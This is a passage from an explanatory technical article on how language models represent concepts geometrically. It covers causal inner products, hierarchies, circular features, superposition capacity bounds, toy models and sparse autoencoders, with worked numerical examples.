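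An equivalent method, *whitening*, multiplies all the unembedding vectors by Σ^(−1/2) and then uses the ordinary dot product. In the example, this turns the parallelogram formed by the four words into a square. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the method to language concepts and treats a dot product near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

In LLaMA-2, most pairs among the 27 relations were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ten verb relations resembled one another, as did the four language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with three of the language pairs but not with French to Spanish. This makes sense because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises every noun.

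Park and colleagues were surprised that the ordinary dot product did almost as well as the causal inner product in LLaMA-2. It made a few errors, such as making the difference between common and rare words look related to many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to capture relations between meanings, but the causal inner product still worked. Cosine similarities that look sensible in one model may therefore be uninformative in another.

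The argument for the causal inner product leaves one number per dimension free, 4,096 in LLaMA-2, so other inner products are possible. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 for simplicity. Their method also needs pairs of single tokens that differ in just one concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. The most serious limitation is still that the method covers only the last layer.

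### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to concepts such as "animal", which has no natural opposite to subtract and can't be held fixed while "mammal" varies freely. Adding an ideal animal vector to the activation should make every animal word more likely without favouring any of them. This requires all animal words to have the same projection onto the vector, and all other words to have a projection of zero. The shared projection also gives the vector a natural length.

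The same reasoning applies to kinds of animal. If the animal vector must not favour birds over mammals, its dot product with bird − mammal must be zero. Similarly, the step from "animal" to "mammal" must be perpendicular to the animal vector. With animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0) and bird = (2, 0, 1), the step mammal − animal is (0, 1, 0) and the difference bird − mammal is (0, −1, 1). Both are perpendicular to the animal vector, whereas the mammal vector has a cosine of 0.89 with it.

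A category with several values is represented by a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the values' vectors. If the model can assign any combination of probabilities to the values, the shape is a *simplex*, the simplest kind of polytope, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. For example, the triangle whose corners are the vectors for mammal, bird and fish should be perpendicular to the animal vector.

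Park and colleagues tested this on the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 80% of its words and projected the other 20% onto it. For most categories, the projections of these held-out words were about as predicted, while those of random words were near zero. The vector from a parent category to its child was also nearly perpendicular to the vector from the grandparent to the parent. They added LLaMA-3 in the version they published in 2025.

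### The same geometry from nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* then ran the published code on word lists that should not have this geometry. It tested emotions and five categories of random words, one of them including "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The random categories also produced simplices and perpendicular differences. Words for joy had projections near zero on the sadness vector, although joy and sadness are opposites. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same shapes in untrained unembedding vectors.

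The critics' explanation is that almost any two vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors further apart.

Three tokens show how this produces a false hierarchy. Suppose that after whitening, "toaster" is (1, 0, 0), "penguin" is (0, 1, 0) and "jelly" is (0, 0, 1). The vector of the nonsense category that contains all three is their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A subcategory that contains only "toaster" has the vector (1, 0, 0), and the step between them is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The dot product of this step with the category vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, just as the theory predicts for "mammal" and "animal". (The critics' own example adds the vectors up instead of averaging them. That gives −2 instead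 of 0, but the average is what Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

The simplices are even weaker evidence, because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle. The emotion result, however, fits the theory, which predicts a projection of zero for every word outside a category, and joy is outside sadness. This means we shouldn't expect subtracting the sadness vector to produce joy. We would need the difference between the joy and sadness vectors to do that.

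Park, the paper's first author, replied that the original experiments did lack baselines and pointed to a second version that had them. One baseline gives each category a random parent. The vector from parent to child, c − p, is then no longer perpendicular to the parent p, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension alone cannot explain the result. However, if p and c are unrelated and perpendicular, p · (c − p) is −|p|², which isn't zero in any number of dimensions. The baseline shows that the pattern requires a child whose words also belong to the parent, but this answers only part of the objection, because nested nonsense categories meet that requirement too.

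The held-out words are better evidence. If the three-token example is given a fourth dimension and a fourth random word at (0, 0, 0, 1), that word's dot product with the nonsense category's vector is zero, so the vector does not identify the new word as a member. Gemma's vectors for WordNet categories mostly did identify held-out members. The model's unembedding vectors therefore encode which words belong together, but the perpendicular differences add little to that finding.

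### Hierarchies in the middle layers

Tests on new examples are also possible away from the last layer. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. Many of the names take several tokens, which rules out the methods based on unembedding vectors. For each step in a chain, they approximated the model's own computation by a linear map:

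parent ≈ W × child + b

Here W is an average of Jacobians, as in the J-lens, but computed for one relation instead of general text. Running the map backwards from a parent such as Japan gives a vector for "part of Japan". The researchers fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

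The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Reading" is the share of test items that the vectors assigned to the right parent. "Changing" is the share for which replacing one parent's vector with another's made the model prefer the new parent. The baseline averages the activations of a parent's children.

| Domain | Reading, averages | Reading, linear map | Changing, averages | Changing, linear map |
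|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 68% | 42% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 10% | 65% |
| Organizations | 35% | 93% | 7% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 18% | 57% |

The vectors wrongly placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. They recognised the dolphin as a cetacean but classed it as a fish. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the facts that the model could already answer in a multiple-choice test. In Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four models, the vectors found the right parent for 80% of organisms but changed the model's answer for only 12%.

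The maps worked best when the researchers limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The hierarchies for places, people and organisms lay in different sets of dimensions but were arranged similarly.

### Concepts as overlapping regions

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot represent the fact that every eagle is a bird but not every bird is an eagle. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes describing a concept by its attributes instead. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "hunts", has a direction d and a threshold. The activations above the threshold along d form a half-space, and a concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. For example, "bird of prey" lies in the half-spaces for both "can fly" and "hunts".

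Concepts form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a *meet* and a *join*. The meet is the region that has the attributes of both concepts, and the join is the smallest concept that covers both.

Because real boundaries are fuzzy, Xiong replaces yes-or-no membership with a score. Each concept gets a profile π, a list of its average projections onto the attribute directions, scaled to length one. The degree to which A is a kind of B is a weighted average over attributes m:

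inclusion(A in B) = sum of φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / sum of φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

The weight φ is large for attributes that are strong in B, and the logistic function σ measures whether A has them too. Suppose the attributes are flying and hunting, and the profiles are (0.71, 0.71) for "eagle" and (0.89, −0.45) for "bird". The inclusion of "eagle" in "bird" is then 0.67 and that of "bird" in "eagle" is 0.55. The first score should be higher, because every eagle is a bird but not every bird is an eagle.

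Xiong tested the idea on five sets of WordNet concepts (animals, plants, food, events and cognition), using GPT-4o to list the attributes and decide which concepts have them. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces a lattice, even if its entries are random, so the existence of a lattice is not evidence for the idea. The relevant test is whether the lattice from the model's activations matches WordNet's hierarchy, and the result depends partly on how well GPT-4o filled in the table.

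### How context moves concepts

All these methods give a concept one fixed vector or region, but an activation also depends on the surrounding text. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how far and in which direction context moves a concept. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others that asked for the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. The displacement of a word is the difference

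φ(w) = h(w in the new sentence) − h(w in the neutral sentence)

The displacements differed from word to word, and the direction that explained the most variance accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. If a context simply added its own vector to every word, all the displacements would be the same.

The differences follow meaning to some extent. In the four models examined most closely, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words such as "hammer" tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These relationships are weak, since a correlation of −0.3 explains only 9% of the variance.

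Different models move words in similar ways. This is hard to test directly because the models have different coordinates and even different numbers of dimensions. Hu and colleagues therefore compared relations between words. They hid the displacements of a fifth of the words in a target model and predicted each from those of the remaining words:

predicted φ(w) = sum of sⱼ φ(wⱼ) / sum of |sⱼ|

The displacements φ(wⱼ) come from the target model, but the weights sⱼ come from a source model and measure how similar the displacements of w and wⱼ are there. If "grief" has a similarity of 0.9 to "sorrow" and 0.1 to "hammer" in the source, its predicted displacement in the target is 0.9 times that of "sorrow" plus 0.1 times that of "hammer". With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, the predictions were better than those made with shuffled weights in Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, at all three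 depths tested.

The arrangement of the words themselves is also similar across the 23 models. Hu and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment, which compares two models' tables of similarities between words and equals 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale. For most pairs of models it stayed above 0.7 at matching depths. The models agreed much more closely with each other than with word2vec, so the similarity reflects more than plain word counts. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had displacements that more closely matched those of the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was much weaker (0.31). Better models may converge on the same geometry, but they may also just have better and more similar training data.

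### Days on a circle, dates on a curve

Some concepts have no single direction even in one fixed context. One example is the circle of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Number the days from Monday = 0 and put day k at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday (0.62, 0.78), Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday (−0.90, −0.43). No single direction usefully separates all seven days. Along (1, 0), for example, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62. Analogies also fail, because "one day later" points in a different direction at each point of the circle. Tuesday − Monday + Thursday should give Friday, but it gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closer to Thursday. To get from any day to the next, the model has to rotate the vector by about 51 degrees instead of adding the same vector each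 time.

The circle probably comes from the training text, like the word analogies. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that neighbouring months, including December and January, occur in similar contexts. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the directions along which the days vary most are always pairs of sine and cosine waves. If the similarity also falls off smoothly with distance, the pair that completes one cycle per week accounts for the most variation, and plotting the days along that pair gives the circle.

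Quantities that don't repeat in a cycle can form open curves. Goodfire lists historical years and the number of characters in a line of text as examples from language models. In image models, colours lie on smooth surfaces, ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. Sakata and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models also capture the structure of human colour perception.

When a model represents a range of values along a curve instead of a straight line, a single neuron can respond most strongly to the middle of the range. If the years from 1900 to 2000 lay on a line, their dot product with any fixed vector would rise or fall steadily from one end to the other, so it could never be highest for 1950. On a curve, it can be highest for 1950 if the vector points towards that year. Curves cause problems for methods that look for straight directions. Sparse autoencoders, for instance,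 tend to break a curve into many features with seemingly unrelated labels.

### Telling a shape from an artefact

To find such a shape, researchers usually average the activations for each value over many sentences and apply *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. They then plot the averages along the first two or three of these directions. The plot is a projection from thousands of dimensions, and it can easily show a misleading circle. For example, seven unrelated vectors of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, form a regular seven-sided figure when projected onto a suitable plane, and we can choose the plane to put them in any order.

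The share of variance in the plane helps to distinguish a true circle from unrelated vectors. For seven unrelated vectors, PCA finds six equally strong directions, so the best plane contains only a third of the variance, whereas for a true circle the plane contains nearly all of it. The order of the points is a second check. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle if mirror images count as the same, so the calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance, provided that nobody used it to choose the plane. The shape should also reappear in sentences that were not used to find it. For years or counts, a stricter test is to fit the curve without some of the values and check that they land where the curve predicts.

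Even a real circle might be two separate concepts plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether a feature with several dimensions splits into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. The two coordinates of a circle meet neither condition. They aren't independent, because on a circle of radius 1 the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero for most days of the week.

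Showing that the model uses the circle requires changing the activations, which none of these checks does. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar problems, such as finding the day two days after Monday, and moved the activation to another point on the circle while the model worked. The answers changed accordingly, so the circle is not just an artefact of the plot.

### Several directions for one concept

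A concept can also have several directions without forming a curve. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for a *cone* of truth, a set of perpendicular vectors whose sums with nonnegative weights all affect whether a model treats a statement as true. They had Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They trained the vectors so that adding them would make the model accept false statements and removing them would make it reject true ones, with little effect on other text. Then they drew random directions from inside the cone and removed each from the model's activations.

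In Qwen2.5-7B, this turned every correct answer into a wrong one for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, it did so for 100% of correct answers with one or two dimensions, but only 54% with three and 27% with five. The larger models thus have at least five perpendicular directions that control these answers, rather than a single truth direction.

It is less clear that all five vectors represent truth. The training rewarded any vector that moved the answer between "Yes" and "No", and a vector for agreement, or for the word "Yes", would also do that. These possibilities could be distinguished with questions where the statement is true but the truthful answer is "No", such as "Is it false that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?"

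## Calculating how many concepts fit in one space

If a model with 4,096 dimensions gave every concept its own perpendicular direction, it could hold at most 4,096 concepts. It would hold fewer if some concepts took up five directions, as truth seems to in Qwen2.5-7B. English alone has far more than 4,096 words. Superposition makes room for many more concepts by letting their directions overlap, but reading one concept then picks up a little of the others. This error depends mostly on how many concepts are active at once, and much less on how many the model stores.

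### Nearly perpendicular directions

Three directions in a plane must overlap substantially. Among any three lines through the origin, two meet at 60 degrees or less, so their cosine is at least 0.5 (ignoring the sign, as in the rest of this calculation).

More dimensions help because the terms in the dot product of two unrelated vectors tend to cancel. Suppose we fill in each of a vector's d entries by tossing a coin, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails, so that every vector has length 1. In four dimensions, two such vectors might be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, ½), with a cosine of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is a sum of 4,096 terms, each of size 1/4,096 with a random sign. Most of them cancel, and the typical cosine is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, about 0.016.

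*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a standard proof that turns this into a count. Let e be the largest cosine we are willing to accept. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random signs is likely to stray from zero, puts the chance that a given pair exceeds e at no more than 2 exp(−d × e² / 2). A set of m vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds e is no more than

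m² × exp(−d × e² / 2)

If this is below 1, the coin tosses must sometimes produce a set with no bad pair, so such a set exists. Solving for m gives

m < exp(d × e² / 4)

With e = 0.1, this comes to about 28,000 vectors for d = 4,096, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. For d = 12,288 it comes to about 2 × 10¹³, since tripling the number of dimensions cubes the count. At these sizes the argument only guarantees that a suitable set exists. A randomly drawn set one-tenth the size would be suitable at least 99% of the time.

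The estimate is very sensitive to e. With e = 0.05 and d = 4,096, it guarantees only about 13 vectors, which is too few to be useful, since 4,096 perpendicular vectors also meet the condition. The number is low because the formula assumes random vectors, and a cosine of 0.05 is only about three times the typical cosine between them, so a few dozen will probably include a pair that exceeds it. A planned arrangement can fit many more by combining the 4,096 coordinate axes with 4,096 vectors that are perpendicular to one another and whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. (Such a set exists because 4,096 is a power of two.) Every axis has a cosine of 1/64 or −1/64 with every added vector, so 8,192 vectors fit with no cosine above 0.016 in size. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the number of vectors that fit, and training might produce better arrangements than random choice does.

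### How many concepts can be active at once

Storing a concept is only useful if later layers can read it. If an activation h is a sum of concept vectors v with strengths x, and every vector has length 1, the dot product of h with the vector for concept i is

vᵢ · h = xᵢ + sum of xⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) over the other active concepts j

The sum on the right is the interference. If k concepts are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, each contributes an error of about 1/√d with a random sign. These errors partly cancel, so their total is about √(k/d). For d = 4,096, that is 0.08 with 25 active concepts and 0.16 with 100, which looks small next to a true signal of 1.

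But a model that stores a million concepts has a million readings that can go wrong, and the largest error is much bigger than the typical one. Among m readings it is roughly √(2 ln m) times as big, which is 5.3 times for a million:

largest false reading ≈ √(2k × ln m / d)

Interference also distorts the readings of concepts that are present, pushing some readings below 1. The table applies the same estimate to both kinds of error for a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions.

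| Concepts active at once | Typical error | Largest false reading | Lowest true reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With 25 active concepts, a threshold of 0.6 separates present concepts from absent ones. With 100, some absent concepts score higher than some present ones, so no threshold separates them. This overlap begins at about 60 active concepts.

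The number of stored concepts affects the largest false reading far less than the number active at once, because it enters the calculation only through its logarithm. Going from a million stored concepts to a billion raises the largest false reading by 22%, whereas having four times as many active at once doubles it. False readings are smaller in a wider model. In the 7,168 dimensions of Kimi K3, 100 active concepts would give a largest false reading of about 0.6, roughly level with the lowest true one.

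Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a rigorous version of this estimate. For any chosen set of k active concepts with strengths of at most 1, and random directions, all m readings lie within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2m / δ)

Keeping the error below 0.5 with 99% probability requires about 3,800 dimensions when 25 out of a million concepts are active. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with up to 24 active concepts and 512 dimensions. A slightly sharper estimate based on the same reasoning came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare.

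This guarantee covers any one combination of concepts, but not all combinations at once. Among a million concepts, there will be some sets of 25 whose overlaps with another concept all have the same sign, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. *How Many Features* requires readings to stay accurate even for these sets. Its construction keeps every cosine below ε/k, here 0.5/25 = 0.02, which takes about 161,000 dimensions instead of 3,800 with the same 99% probability. A better arrangement might need fewer dimensions, but *How Many Features* also proves that the number needed must grow almost as fast as the square of k for any linear way of reading. Adding a bias and an activation function, as a neuron does, hardly lowers this requirement.

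The smaller requirement is probably the relevant one for ordinary text, since misreading a combination that almost never occurs does little harm to a model's overall performance. Meeting only that requirement is less reassuring when someone chooses the input to confuse the model, because that person can search for the combinations it misreads.

### Compressed sensing

These limits apply to reading a concept with a single dot product. *Compressed sensing*, a field of mathematics that began to grow quickly in the mid-2000s, studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one when most of the numbers in the long list are zero. Its methods use more elaborate calculations, which can separate overlapping concepts that a dot product can't.

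Suppose the vectors for three concepts A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the three vectors are all positive (0.6, 0.8 and 1), even though the activation could consist of one unit of C alone, or of 0.6 units of A and 0.8 of B. A standard method in compressed sensing selects the combination whose strengths have the smallest total size. The total is 1 for C alone and 1.4 for A and B, so the method selects C alone.

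This method can recover every combination of k concepts exactly using a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(m/k). Doubling the number of active concepts takes about twice as many dimensions, while linear reading with the same guarantee needs almost four times as many.

A single neuron can't do this, because it computes only one dot product. Several layers could, for example by finding the strongest concept, subtracting it and reading what is left. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run similar algorithms. A model might therefore use concepts that are packed too densely for a linear probe to read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is missing. However, the proof doesn't show that training leads language models to do this.

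Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders have the same limits as linear probes because both estimate all the features in one step. The best way to estimate them in more than one step depends on the activations. Subtracting the strongest feature first works well in language models, where a few features are strong and the rest drop off quickly in strength. It has a smaller advantage in image models, where the strengths are more even.

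### What small networks learn

The calculations show how many concepts could fit, but not what training produces. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect completely, hoping to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers now dispute that description of neurons.

The input x lists the strengths of a few invented features. A matrix W, with one column per feature, compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx, and the same matrix rebuilds the list:

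x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains one adjustable constant for each feature. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to features the researchers marked as important. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between the features' vectors, so each rebuilt value contains the same kind of interference as the formula for vᵢ · h.

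One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

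Opposite directions work because of the ReLU. If two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and only the first is active, the dot product for the second is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. Errors occur only when both are active and cancel each other. For independent features, this happens 4% of the time if each is active 20% of the time, and 1% if each is active 10%. In the pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.31, so even a single active feature produces a false positive reading for each of its neighbours. A negative value of b can remove these readings, but it also weakens the true ones unless the vectors are made longer.

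Elhage and colleagues also defined how much of a dimension each feature gets. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, build on the formula

share of feature i = |wᵢ|⁴ / sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself

A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1 / (1 + 1) = ½, and each corner of the pentagon has ⅖. In the last two arrangements, the shares add up to the number of dimensions the features occupy, so the features use all of the space.

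Ivanov and colleagues prove that when toy networks fill their space in this way, the features fall into groups, and each feature interferes only with others in its group. In their illustration, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. A list of five separate vectors wouldn't show this structure.

The toy networks differ from language models in many ways, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over. For example, most of the toy networks' features were active independently of one another, whereas the concepts in a text are usually related.

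### When concepts occur together

A good arrangement depends on whether the concepts are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. *Incidental* interference occurs between concepts that share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, which might include marine biology and abstract algebra. *Structural* interference reflects a real relationship, such as the one between the days of the week.

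An informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, gives an example of the incidental kind. They trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features, where only one set could be active at a time. Overlaps between features from different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were strongly negative. Large overlaps between the sets do little harm, because the network never has to read features from both sets at once.

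In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text instead of invented features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each of 1.6 million passages. They then trained the same kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to compress these records.

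Interference can help a network represent words that always appear together. The network can give two such words the same vector, with a length of √½. The dot product of each vector with itself is ½, and so is its dot product with the other, so when both words are present, the readout for each is ½ + ½ = 1. Half of this correct value is interference from the other word. Sharing a vector uses one dimension instead of two, and the squared weights add up to 1 instead of 2. The smaller total is an advantage because *weight decay*, a common part of training, penalises large weights.

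Real words don't always appear together, so networks combine this arrangement with the filtering that the toy models use. In the network's reconstruction, "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled one another. For words related to the Beatles, the network explained more than half of the variance when the words appeared in context, but almost none when a word appeared alone. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

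The drawback is that unusual combinations become harder to read. If one of the two words that normally occur together appears alone, both get a reading of ½. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", which a model has to understand without the words that usually accompany "Christmas".

The effect was stronger with fewer dimensions and with weight decay. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 dimensions every feature had its own direction. The shape of a set of concept vectors may therefore depend on how many dimensions are available for them, as well as on what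 the concepts mean.

Correlated data also makes separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between feature vectors across ten toy networks for each kind of data. The cosines of different networks had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18 when the features were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when they were all correlated. Olah and colleagues had found that, in a simple network with 100 independent features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections agreed between two training runs but the interference did not. With correlated data, an overlap can recur in every run because it reflects which features occur together, so agreement between runs is not a reliable way to tell real structure from noise.

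A map or a circle can also form without correlations in the data, if the task requires calculating with the underlying quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 American cities to give the position of one city relative to another, showing it each pair only once. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training, explaining 98% of the variance. The network uses these coordinates to work out its answers, since its accuracy fell just from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates.

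### Measured overlaps

The capacity formulas assume random directions, but measured concept vectors overlap far more than random directions would. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the cosines between its 500 "Tell me about" vectors in Gemma3-27B, which has 5,376 dimensions, average 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.281. For random directions, the standard deviation would be 1/√5,376 = 0.014, about a twentieth of the measured value. Random directions would have this large a standard deviation in a space of about 13 dimensions.

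Subtracting a common baseline from every vector leaves differences that point in opposing directions, so positive and negative cosines tend to balance out. Their average being near zero is therefore not evidence of randomness.

The vectors overlap partly because many of the 500 concepts are related in meaning, and partly because the method also captures what kind of answer the model was about to give. The shared direction that contrasts factual knowledge with confusion accounts for only about two fifths of the squared overlap. After removing a nearly identical direction from some of the vectors, the researchers found further shared directions, including one that contrasts casual with formal language.

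The choice of baseline alone can produce large cosines between concept vectors. In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) made vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism in Qwen3.5-4B by subtracting the activation for one neutral prompt from the activation for each concept. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. Even if the original activations had been orthogonal and equally long, the cosines would have been 0.5, because the same activation was subtracted from each.

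Deng also added the vectors to the running model. Each had a cosine of about 0.65 with the final activation when added alone, but only 0.38 to 0.43 when all three were added together. Deng attributes the drop to the overlap between the vectors, but under plain addition, overlap should raise the cosines. If three vectors of equal length have cosines of 0.8 with one another, their sum has a cosine of 0.93 with each. The cosines more likely dropped because the model broke down, since it could no longer predict ordinary text at that strength.

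Large overlaps make simple reading much harder. If the errors from active concepts had the spread measured in Gemma and random signs, 13 active concepts would produce a typical error as large as the true signal. This doesn't mean that the model can hold only a dozen concepts at once, because it needn't read a concept with the concept's own vector. As in the example of "cat" and "happy", a separate probe can ignore the part that two vectors share. *How Many Features* extends this to any number of concepts. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors c, choose two more directions p and q that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other, and set

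concept vector = c + 3p, and probe = c + 3q

Any two concept vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, yet each probe responds almost only to its own concept, because p and q barely overlap. A model can therefore have a large spread of cosines without being short of space, but a plain dot product with a concept vector is then an unreliable way to measure that concept. This construction uses longer vectors, and the proof requires many more dimensions. If all the vectors and probes have lengths close to 1, the vectors for different concepts must again be nearly perpendicular for the probes to read them accurately.

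The calculations show that a few thousand dimensions can hold enough concepts, which answers one objection to the linear representation hypothesis. We can't use them to work out how many concepts a trained model has learned, because that depends on the training data and on what we count as one concept. To predict the errors in a real model, we would also need to know how strong the active concepts are and how often they occur together.

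A researcher also cannot tell from the amount of crowding how well a particular concept vector will work. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, the signal-to-noise ratio that tracks a vector's quality had a correlation of only −0.01 with the largest overlap between features and −0.33 with the number of features active at once. The texts used to build a vector may therefore matter more than how crowded the space is.

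## Counting the concepts present at one token position

The number of concepts active at one token position largely determines how much they interfere with each other. This number is hard to measure because an activation can be split into a sum of vectors in infinitely many ways. Researchers have to choose which vectors to use and how strong each must be to count as present. Depending on these choices, counts for Claude models range from one or two concepts per position to a few hundred.

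### Splitting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its list of vectors from the activations themselves. It has two parts, and researchers usually train it on activations from a single layer, recorded over many texts. The *encoder* computes a strength f for every feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Each feature has its own vector w and constant b. The *decoder* rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

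h′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector and each d is the direction of one feature. This is the same sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers who train an SAE assume the hypothesis rather than test it.

An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Without further limits it could simply copy its input, using one feature for the positive values of each dimension and another for the negative ones. That would rebuild every activation perfectly and reveal nothing. Training therefore minimises

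loss = |h − h′|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + f₃|d₃| + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum in brackets penalises active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise reduce it just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

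In a small example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same three vectors, and c is zero. For the activation (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and −1. If λ is 1 and every b is −0.5, the strengths are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rebuilt activation is (2.5, 0.5). The error is 0.5 and the penalty is 3, so the loss is 3.5. Rebuilding the activation exactly would take strengths of 3 and 1, which would reduce the error to 0 but raise the penalty to 4, for a loss of 4.

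If λ is 2, the same settings give a loss of 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. Lowering every b to −1 gives the strengths 2, 0 and 0, with an error of 2 and a penalty of 4, so the loss falls to 6. For the same activation, the best SAE now has one active feature instead of two.

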